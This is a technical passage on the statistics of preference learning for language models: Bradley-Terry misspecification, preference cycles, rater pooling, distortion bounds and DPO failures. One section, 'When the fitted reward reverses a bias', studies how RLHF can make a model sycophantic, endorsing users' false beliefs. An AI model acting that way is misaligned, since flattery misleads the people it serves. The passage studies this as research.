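The upper bound is close when labelers are divided but far too high when they nearly agree. At 0.99 it is uninformative, because predicting 0.5 everywhere never adds more than 0.69 to the loss. The lower bound is loose partly because the proof replaces δ(1 − δ) with the smaller δ². Keeping the original factor would raise the bound for the 0.7 cycle from 0.022 to 0.050. The theory excludes unanimous preferences because their log-odds are infinite.

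The consistent order's triangle sum is one third of the cycle's, so its triangle-curl is one ninth of the cycle's, or 0.16. Its excess risk is 0.0056, below the bound of 0.0066.

Excess risk is only indirectly related to how the trained policy behaves. Wills and colleagues connect it to contextual preference accuracy. In DPO, this is how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's, from what it was under the reference policy. Accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most √2 times the square root of the excess risk. For the cycle, this bound is 0.33 and the actual shortfall is 0.13. For the consistent order, there is no shortfall because the fitted scores still rank every pair correctly.

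### Why a larger network leaves the second term

The score-approximation term, with the factor 1/8, measures how far the class is from matching s*, so a larger class reduces it. The triangle-curl depends only on people's preferences and on which responses they compare. Even a network with billions of parameters can't reduce it, because the network outputs one number per response, and differences between such numbers sum to zero around every triangle.

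Wills and colleagues give a rate for ReLU networks. If the slope of s* is bounded, and prompts and responses have d numerical features in total, the first term falls roughly as (depth × width)^(−4/d). This guaranteed rate is slow for realistic d. With 100 features, halving the term would require increasing depth × width by a factor of 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The term vanishes in the limit, but a developer who sees a persistent error can't conclude that the triangle-curl is responsible.

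Measuring the triangle-curl directly would settle the question, but Wills and colleagues leave an estimator to future work. The curl is hard to estimate from few labels. With one label per pair, every estimated log-odds is infinite. With ten labels per pair and win probabilities near 0.7, sampling noise adds about 1.4 to the expected squared sum for a triangle. The true squared sum in the consistent order is 0.72, so an estimator would have to subtract a noise term about twice as large as the quantity being estimated.

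### When winners and losers come from separate sources

Comparison data often reach the developer as triplets of a prompt, a winner and a loser. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the condition for a Bradley-Terry representation in terms of these triplets. Let P(x, y, y') be the probability that a triplet has prompt x, winner y and loser y'. The preferences follow Bradley-Terry if and only if some positive function h satisfies

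P(x, y, y') / P(x, y', y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y')

for every pair that occurs. The left side is the odds that y beats y', and log h is the score. Around a triangle, the three odds must therefore multiply to 1. In the 0.7 cycle they multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7.

Drawing the winner and the loser independently is one way to satisfy the condition. Suppose a developer takes winners from a strong model that produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and losers from a weak model that produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The odds that A beats B are then (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.2) = 2.5. The odds that B beats C are also 2.5, and the odds that A beats C are 6.25, which is exactly 2.5². Pukdee and colleagues prove that independent draws from any two sources satisfy the condition, and that a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its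 probability as a loser.

Conversely, if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, some dataset with independent winners and losers would have the same win probabilities, but the winners and losers in the developer's own dataset may not be independent. When a person picks the better of two responses, the winning response usually depends on the losing one, even if the person follows Bradley-Terry perfectly.

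Pukdee and colleagues note that a developer who synthesizes comparisons can enforce independence by design. This guarantees that a score exists, but the score may not reflect what people want. In the example, the score measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one. If the strong model also writes longer answers, length will raise the score whether or not readers like longer answers.

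### Where cycles come from

Even one careful person can have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) lists comparing options along several dimensions as one of the standard explanations for this, citing Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Suppose a reader picks the more accurate of two answers if their accuracy differs by at least ten percentage points, and otherwise picks the one that is easier to read. Answer A is 80% accurate and very easy to read, B is 85% accurate and fairly easy, and C is 90% accurate and hard. The reader prefers A to B and B to C for readability, but C to A for accuracy.

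*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same mechanism to build test data. The researchers took prompts with four responses, each rated on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and chose three responses that beat one another in a circle when a different quality decides each pair. This shows that cycles can be constructed from ordinary ratings, but not how often a person would switch criteria in this way.

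Pooling labels can also create cycles, even when every labeler is consistent. If a third of labelers rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then each response beats the next by two to one, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Pooling consistent labelers cannot produce a stronger uniform cycle. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three win probabilities add up to at most 2. In the 0.7 cycle they add up to 2.1, so some labelers must have cyclic preferences themselves.

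*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three labelers each rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. The result also holds under a model that favors some responses over others. But any given three responses can still be unlikely to form a cycle. With three labelers and uniformly random rankings, the probability is 1/18, or about 5.6%, however many other responses there are.

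### Cycles that are only noise

A cycle in a dataset is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, because random choices produce cycles too. The next table shows how often a cycle appears when each pair gets one independent vote.

| Preferences | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Chance of A over B over C over A | Chance of the reverse cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
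| Bradley-Terry | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.845 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 15% |
| Consistent order | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 14.7% | 6.3% | 21% |
| True cycle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 34.3% | 2.7% | 37% |

A labeler who follows Bradley-Terry exactly can still produce cycles 15% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the two directions of a cycle must be equally likely, which is equivalent to the triangle condition. Detecting an imbalance between them requires repeated votes on the same three responses.

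Even a very large collection of human comparisons may not reveal cyclic preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to questions. At least 95% come from a source that infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, counting a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if its vote score is higher. Vote scores are single numbers, so preferences inferred this way cannot form a cycle.

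*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of language models used as judges and concludes that preference cycles are common, especially for weaker judges, and that their frequency varies between models and tasks. Noise alone could produce this pattern, because a judge that chooses more randomly also produces more cycles.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed much of the noise by using the judge's probabilities instead of single votes, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and querying the judge twice per order. They compared the answers of three models at a time on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences as a judge were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similarly good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo,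 the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% for every set of models.

Random preferences would form cycles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were not far from random. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not distinguish the answers by quality and mostly followed its biases. They also found that a preference for the answer in a particular position contributes to the cycles but does not fully explain them. Both judges are now old models, and the stronger one had far fewer cycles.

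The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged each pair of models' results over all instructions. None of the 1,140 triples among the 20 models was cyclic, although the size of the win rates still deviated from Bradley-Terry. The average is what matters for ranking models, but a reward model has to score the answers to each prompt, where the cycles occur.

Pokharel and colleagues use the coefficient of consistency, a classical measure equal to 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. That maximum approaches a quarter of all triples as the number of items grows. In their simulated Bradley-Terry data, consistency rose steadily as they added items, but it leveled off when language models ranked real cases for emergency care or housing. This suggests that the models' inconsistency is more than Bradley-Terry noise, although how quickly chance cycles disappear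 in a simulation depends on how far apart the scores are. The coefficient also misses violations without cycles. It would be 1 for majority votes in the consistent order above, which has a positive triangle-curl.

### A test against any single ordering

Chawla and colleagues tested for structure beyond noise more directly. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between the two items in each of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 items, in each of four tasks. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with repeated samples.

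They measured how far the win probabilities fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. For comparison, they fitted an increasing curve that predicts each win probability from the difference in the two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated shortfall for nearly every model and task. It was also larger within each reported combination of wording and order, so differences between prompts do not explain it.

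The excess varied widely. For most models it was largest on the moral dilemmas, with a median of up to 0.09. For GPT-OSS 20B on jokes it was 0.01, meaning that win probabilities fell short by about one percentage point more than noise would produce. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was 0.0002. A shortfall can occur without a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, the order is consistent and the shortfall is 0.3. Some violations were real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

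The proposed explanation is that each language model mixes several consistent orderings, as a group of labelers would. In most cases, a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. Answers can be inconsistent even when an objectively correct order exists. For city populations, two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third and the dominant one ranked it 41st, though Denver is the 19th-largest US city.

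But mixtures can't be the whole explanation. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ordering, even though the test had rejected any single ordering for the same model and task. The same happened with three models on half-lives.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. The fitted mixture gave 59% of the weight to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protects doctors and executives at their expense. This is direct evidence that pooled human judgments can combine opposing orders, although these judgments were about whom a car should hit rather than which of two answers is better.

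*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive and filters the data before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The pipeline keeps pairs whose original labels agree with a trusted reward model and with at least one other check, either a second reward model or language-model judges. Because the trusted model gives each response a single score, labels that agree with it cannot form a cycle. Filtering makes the data easier to fit with a score, but a good fit to the filtered data does not show that a score could represent the labelers' own preferences.

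## What a misspecified preference fit converges to

Even when no score can represent people's preferences, a reward model fit by maximum likelihood still converges as comparisons accumulate. In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White showed that, under similar conditions, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the model class with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, the same limit Berk had found for Bayesian learners. This is again a projection, with KL divergence in place of squared error.

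### The projection for comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues prove a version for comparisons. For a given prompt, let p(y, y') be the true probability that y beats y', and let w(y, y') be that pair's share of the data. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss of a score function r equals a constant plus

Σ w(y, y') · KL( p(y, y'), σ( r(y) − r(y') ) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs and KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Under realizability, some r makes every term zero, so the weights don't affect the answer as long as they are positive. Otherwise a better fit to one pair means a worse fit to another, and the weights determine the compromise.

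If the scores are unrestricted, setting the derivative to zero gives a condition for each response y:

Σ w(y, y') σ( r(y) − r(y') ) = Σ w(y, y') p(y, y'), summed over the other responses y'.

The left side is the predicted share of comparisons that y wins, and the right side is the actual share. The fit therefore reproduces every response's overall win rate, even if its prediction for every individual pair is wrong. In the 0.7 cycle, each response wins half of its comparisons, as equal scores predict.

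Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on 16 artificial items. They started with preferences that follow Bradley-Terry and altered them so that no score fits, while keeping the projection the same. After 131,072 comparisons, a small network's scores were close to the projection in both cases, with root-mean-square errors of 0.10 for the original preferences and 0.07 for the altered ones. The average error in the win probabilities was 0.03 for the original but still 0.07 for the altered.

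### The choice of pairs changes the fit

In the consistent order from the previous section, the higher-ranked of any two responses wins 70% of the time. The next table shows the fit to unlimited data when labelers compare some pairs more often than others.

| Comparisons in the data | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| A with C ten times as often as the others | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
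| A with C a tenth as often as the others | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Only neighbors (A with B, B with C) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.845 |
| Only A with B and A with C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

In the last two rows, the model fits every pair in its data exactly. Its errors are on the pair that labelers never compared, so a test set with the same mix of pairs would not reveal them.

No choice of weights reverses the order of two responses in this example. But in the 0.7 cycle, the response that ranks first depends on which pairs labelers compare. If they never compare C with A, the fitted order is A, B, C, and the model predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If they never compare A with B, B ranks first, and if they never compare B with C, C ranks first.

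In RLHF, the responses in a comparison often come from the policy itself. If they are drawn independently, a pair's weight is proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities. A pair whose responses each have probability 10% gets 100 times the weight of a pair whose responses each have probability 1%. When training changes the policy and the developer collects new comparisons, the projection moves, as it did for the walking app.

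Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, and the others ranked between 74% and 78%. They attribute the differences to how well the training pairs determine scores on the test responses and to how far apart the learned scores are. However, the test labels came from another reward model, so a score could represent them by construction. The experiment therefore can't show how much misspecification in human labels contributed.

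### Pooling raters who disagree

Suppose 30% of raters prefer response a to response b by 10 units, and 70% prefer b by 1 unit. On average, a is better by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3. Every rater follows Bradley-Terry exactly, so in pooled comparisons a wins with probability

0.3 × σ(10) + 0.7 × σ(−1) = 0.300 + 0.188 = 0.488.

Option *b* wins about 51% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. The strength of the minority's preference hardly matters, because its members choose *a* almost every time whether they prefer it by 5 units or by 500. Option *a* never wins more than 48.8% of the comparisons, however much the minority gains from it.

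The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences perfectly, but its score does not measure average benefit. With only two responses, every win probability corresponds to some score gap, which here is 0.05 in favor of b. The triangle-curl is zero, and the reward class can contain a function that reproduces the pooled preferences exactly.

An identity separates the two problems. For a given pair, let p_i be rater i's own probability of choosing the first response, p̄ the average over raters, and q the model's prediction. Then

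average of KL(p_i, q) = average of KL(p_i, p̄) + KL(p̄, q).

The left side is the excess logistic risk relative to predicting each rater's true probabilities. The first term on the right is aggregation error, which comes from predicting the same probability for raters who differ. The second is representation error, which comes from scores that fail to match the pooled probabilities. This can happen because the reward class is too limited or because no score can represent the preferences.

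| Raters | Aggregation error | Representation error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% prefer a by 10, 70% prefer b by 1 | 0.285 | 0 |
| One rater with a 0.7 cycle | 0 | 0.082 |
| Three equal groups whose fixed rankings form a cycle | 0.637 | 0.057 |

A larger network with the same inputs can't reduce aggregation error, but a model that also takes the rater's identity as input could. We can't tell from the size of this error whether the model prefers the wrong response. If 70% preferred b by 10 and 30% preferred a by 1, aggregation error would be higher, at 0.351, yet the pooled comparisons would correctly favor b.

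### Preference learning as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. In the paper's example, an assistant helps high school students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which greatly harms the minority who need it.

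A Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a classical voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs, unrestricted scores, and a small penalty on large scores that guarantees a unique solution.

The condition on win rates explains the result. With equal weights, the fit must satisfy

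Σ σ( r(y) − r(y') ) = Σ p(y, y')

for each response y. If both sums also include y itself, with a win probability of 1/2, the left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A higher win rate therefore requires a higher score. The penalty adds a term that also increases with r(y), so the order stays the same.

If labelers compare independent draws from a distribution μ, the same argument without the penalty gives each response's win rate against opponents drawn from μ. With other ways of choosing pairs, win rates no longer determine the order, because a response compared only with weak opponents can win often and still receive a low score.

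The Borda count can disagree with both the majority and average utility, even when those two agree. Suppose 60% of raters always rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% always rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time. If the developer left out C, which hardly anyone likes, the fit would rank A first.

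The majority could also make A come first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average win rate to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count can give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

When raters always choose the response they prefer, a response's Borda count is also its average percentile across raters. Each rater contributes the share of responses they like less than that one, with ties counting half, rather than its utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation in which each response is a number x between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is x for everyone. From 0.8 up, it is 2x for half the raters and 0 for the other half, so the average utility is still x. But the Borda count falls from 0.9 just below x = 0.8 to between 0.45 and 0.55 above it. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

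Preference learning recovers the correct order of average utilities if a rater's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, at least for most ordinary distributions. Random carelessness might meet this condition, but a group that consistently needs information about grants does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

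They found signs of this problem in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. This happened on 52% of prompts after training on the helpfulness labels, 4% after training on the harmlessness labels, and 25% after training on both. The model trained on harmlessness was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so neither set of labels could replace the other.

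### Distortion

How much average utility can pooling cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by distortion:

distortion = (highest achievable average utility) / (average utility of the learned policy),

with unlimited data and in the worst case over populations of raters. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that the policy may provide only a fifth of what was possible. Each rater has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y' with probability σ( s(u(y) − u(y')) ). The number s describes how sharply raters choose. (Gölz and colleagues write β for it, which is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At s = 5, a rater chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

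Besides RLHF, they study Nash learning, which never fits a score. It looks for the policy whose worst expected win margin against any other allowed policy is as high as possible. Their main results, for large s, are as follows:

| Method | Distortion without a KL constraint | Distortion with a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about s and order s² | At least exponential in s |
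| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Any method, if each rater compares one pair | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion because the analysis assumes the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses to each prompt. If developers don't draw the two responses in a comparison independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed s. The lower bound of s/2 also applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each rater compares several pairs.

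The exact lower bound for any method is (s/2)(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)), which is 2.5 at s = 5 and 5.0 at s = 10. For example, at s = 10, a long list of responses could include one with utility 1 for 10% of raters and 0 for the rest, while each of the others has utility 0 for that 10% and 0.022 for the remaining 90%. Raters then split 50 to 50 on every pair, so the data can't show which response is special. That response has an average utility of 0.1, while the others average 0.02, so a method that has to guess loses a factor of about five.

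The exponential loss under a KL constraint arises because the best response may be out of reach. The policy then chooses among the rest by their fitted scores, which can depend on comparisons with the unreachable response. Suppose that, at s = 10, labelers compare a model's answers almost exclusively with an expert's answer. The expert's answer is worth 1 to everyone, but the model almost never produces it. Answer X is worth 0.5 to everyone. Answer Y is worth 1 for 2% of people and 0 for the rest.

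X beats the expert's answer 0.7% of the time, since everyone clearly prefers the expert's. Y beats it 1.0% of the time, because the 2% who like Y are indifferent between Y and the expert's answer. RLHF therefore favors Y, whose average utility is 0.02, over X, whose average utility is 0.5. This is a 25-fold loss, and the worst-case factor in examples of this kind grows as e^(s/2). Nash learning compares X and Y directly and picks X, which wins 97% of the time against Y.

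These ratios describe the worst-case population, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how much real populations lose. But the bounds show that Nash learning is safer in the worst case, even when every rater follows Bradley-Terry. They also apply to leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to votes from many users.

### When the fitted reward reverses a bias

Raters may have a systematic bias, such as preferring answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies when such a bias reaches the reward model. It defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, and divides the responses to a prompt containing such a belief into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. The tilt of the preferences is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, with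 responses drawn from the reference policy. The reward gap is the average fitted score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses.

If preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the scores are unrestricted, the tilt and the reward gap are equal. Otherwise they can have opposite signs. In Shapira and colleagues' counterexample, responses A and B agree with the user, and responses C and D correct the user. The reference policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

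| Agreeing and correcting response | Share of such pairs | True chance that the agreeing one wins | Log-odds | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 12.5% | 0.414 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
| A and D | 4.2% | 0.126 | −1.94 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 62.5% | 0.356 | −0.59 | 0.47 |
| B and D | 20.8% | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.58 |

The tilt is +0.316, so preferences favor agreement on average, entirely because B beats D so often. The reward gap is −0.066, so the fitted reward favors correction. D beats C 94% of the time and C beats B 64% of the time, so the three form a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, and the fit reduces B's large advantage over D to a small one.

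Under weak optimization, the reward gap determines which way the policy moves. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the share of agreeing responses falls from 60% to about 58%, even though raters lean toward agreement. The misspecification happens to help here. But if C and D were the agreeing responses and the numbers stayed the same, raters would favor correction and the reward model would make the policy more sycophantic.

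Shapira and colleagues also prove that a large enough tilt determines the sign of the gap. If all true and fitted win probabilities between the two groups lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ζ on average, then

reward gap ≥ tilt − ζ / ( δ(1 − δ) ).

In the counterexample, δ is 0.02 and ζ is 0.17, so the tilt would have to exceed 8.8 to guarantee a positive gap. That is impossible, because no log-odds within these limits exceeds 3.9. With the same δ, a tilt of 0.316 would guarantee a positive gap only if the average error were below 0.006.

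The reward gap is easier to measure than the tilt, since it doesn't require new human judgments. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

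We can't tell from these measurements whether the raters shared the bias or the fit created it. Differences in style may also explain part of the gap, because the two sets of responses came from different system instructions.

### What agnostic consistency bounds still guarantee

A developer might settle for a weaker guarantee, that a reward model with nearly the lowest logistic loss in its class also ranks pairs nearly as well as the best member of that class. *Mind the Gap* studies agnostic bounds of this kind, which have the form

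excess ranking error + M_rank ≤ Γ( excess logistic loss + M_log ).

Ranking error is how often the model's preferred response loses the comparison. Both excesses are relative to the best function in the class, and Γ is increasing. The minimizability gaps M_rank and M_log are each the lowest average error of any single function in the class, minus the average error if one could choose the best function for each pair separately.

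Under realizability, M_log is zero. For the 0.7 cycle with unrestricted scores, M_log equals the representation error of 0.082. The bound still holds under misspecification, but M_log sets a floor that more data can't lower.

For typical neural networks, even the realizable version can be useless. *Mind the Gap* considers classes in which every function gives almost the same score to both responses in some pair, such as two near-synonyms. On that pair, a model that scores all responses equally has nearly the lowest logistic loss in the class, yet it can rank the pair wrongly every time. Any Γ that covers all data distributions must therefore be at least 1, which is already the maximum ranking error. The proof relies on data consisting only of pairs whose two responses get nearly equal scores from every function in the class, which makes the result less alarming. If a network can correctly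 rank a finite set of pairs with consistent, noiseless labels, it can also enlarge its score gaps until the problem disappears.

A minimum score gap restores the guarantee. If every function in the class separates every two responses by at least γ, and some functions attain exactly γ in either direction, then Γ(t) = t/γ for a reward model and t/(βγ) for DPO. For the 0.7 cycle with γ = 1, the best-fitting scores are 1, 0 and −1, M_log is 0.305 and M_rank is 0.133. The bound on these scores' excess ranking error is then 0.17, but the actual excess is zero because no ranking of a cycle orders more than two of the three pairs correctly.

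Continuous networks generally can't meet this requirement. If a network prefers one response for some prompts and the other response for others, the two scores must be equal somewhere in between. *Mind the Gap* therefore also analyzes a loss that penalizes gaps smaller than γ without forbidding them, which adds another term to the bound. This term can vanish when labels are noiseless. But if every pair splits 70 to 30, the term is 0.54 for the logistic loss at γ = 1, even with unrestricted scores. The bound is then uninformative, because ranking every pair the wrong way would add only 0.4 to the error.

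All of these bounds measure agreement with the pooled labels. In the example where 30% of raters prefer a by 10 units, ranking b first gives the lowest possible ranking error, although a is better on average.

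## When the policy class is too small: direct preference optimization and two-stage RLHF

Training on comparisons can produce a bad policy even when people's preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly and the developer has unlimited data. If the policy class contains the optimal policy π* and the reward class contains the true score r*, two-stage RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO) both find π*. If the policy class is too small, DPO can produce a worse policy than the one it started from.

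### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. The derivation has four steps:

1. Start from the policy that maximizes J, which is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r*(x, y)/β ) / Z(x). The number Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Solve this equation for the score: r*(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).
3. Subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels, so Bradley-Terry gives the probability that y beats y' in terms of π* and π_ref alone.
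4. Replace π* with an adjustable policy π_θ, and choose the weights θ that make the observed choices most likely.

The quantity that takes the place of the score is the implicit reward,

r̂_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

In the earlier example with a plain answer and a better one, the optimal policy at β = 1 raises the better answer's probability from 10% to 23.2% and lowers the plain one's from 90% to 76.8%. The implicit rewards are log(2.32) = 0.84 for the better answer and log(0.853) = −0.16 for the plain one. They differ by 1, the true gap in scores.

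Step 1 assumes that every policy is available. Its formula gives π*, the best of all possible distributions over responses, but a network with a fixed number of weights can represent only some distributions. If the network cannot represent π*, the best policy it can represent generally does not satisfy the formula. Step 4 still produces a policy, but that policy is not guaranteed to have a high J. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) likewise argues that the two methods optimize different objectives when a condition behind their equivalence fails.

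According to *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), DPO minimizes the ordinary reward-model loss, but over the implicit rewards of the policy class instead of a reward class. With unlimited data, it therefore converges to the KL projection of r* onto those implicit rewards. As with any projection under misspecification, the result depends on how often labelers compare each pair.

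### Three responses and one parameter

Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with a probability of one third. Raising θ moves probability from B to A.

The implicit rewards of A and B relative to C are βθ and −βθ. Unless θ = 0, which makes all three rewards equal, one of them is above C's reward and the other is below it. The true rewards of A and B are both above C's, so no value of θ fits all the comparisons.

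| Pair | True gap in reward | Implicit gap | Value of βθ that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |
| B minus C | 2 | −βθ | −2 |
| A minus C | 1 | βθ | 1 |

A policy that favors B needs a negative θ, but comparisons of A with C push θ up. Gopalan and colleagues computed the fit for two sets of comparison counts. Their figures correspond to β = 1, and the last row adds the exact optimum of J for that β.

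| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, A with C ten times as often as the others | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 1.90 |
| Best θ for J | −1.0 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO makes A more than twice as likely as B, although people prefer B to A 73% of the time. The average reward also falls below that of the reference policy. The calculation uses exact preference probabilities, so more comparisons in the same proportions would not help. The reversal occurs once labelers compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. A larger β does not prevent it, because the data determine the product βθ, so doubling β halves θ without changing its sign.

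Good coverage doesn't prevent it either. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so none is rare. The problem also isn't robust in Banerjee and Gopalan's sense, since βθ can be anywhere between −2 and 1 depending on the counts.

Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward in this way. The reference policy belongs to the class and has a KL penalty of zero. The policy that maximizes J must match or exceed the reference policy's J, and because its KL penalty cannot be negative, its average reward must be at least as high as the reference policy's.

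### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified method that adds a correction δ to each implicit reward. In the example, it gives A and B the same correction c and leaves C alone. Relative to C, the fitted rewards of A and B are βθ + c and −βθ + c. Setting βθ = −0.5 and c = 1.5 makes these 1 and 2, the correct values. All three comparisons fit, so the counts no longer affect the result.

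The correction must not change which policy is best. Near the reference policy, a small increase in θ raises A's probability by as much as it lowers B's. Adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B therefore gives no reason to move θ in either direction. For a general policy with weights θ₀ at the start, the condition on the corrections is

E[ δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ₀(y|x) ] = 0,

where the average is over prompts and responses from the reference policy. Corrections of this kind, together with the implicit rewards, are enough to represent any reward function near the reference policy.

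This argument is accurate only for large β, when the optimal policy stays close to the reference. In the example, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 at β = 10, and the exact optimum is −0.053. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, and the optimum is about −1.0. With θ = −0.5, AuxDPO raises the average reward to 2.20 and achieves almost four fifths of the possible gain in J, regardless of which pairs labelers compare most often.

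For language models, AuxDPO trains two corrections per comparison, one for each response, alongside the network's weights. The condition on δ contains one equation per weight, and the largest model tested has 8 billion weights. Even the whole UltraFeedback dataset, with about 340,000 comparisons, would supply only 680,000 corrections. If the gradients of the responses in the dataset are linearly independent, the only corrections that satisfy the condition exactly are all zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. The experiments therefore use a looser method than the one in the theorem, which penalizes violations of the condition within each batch and keeps the corrections from vanishing.

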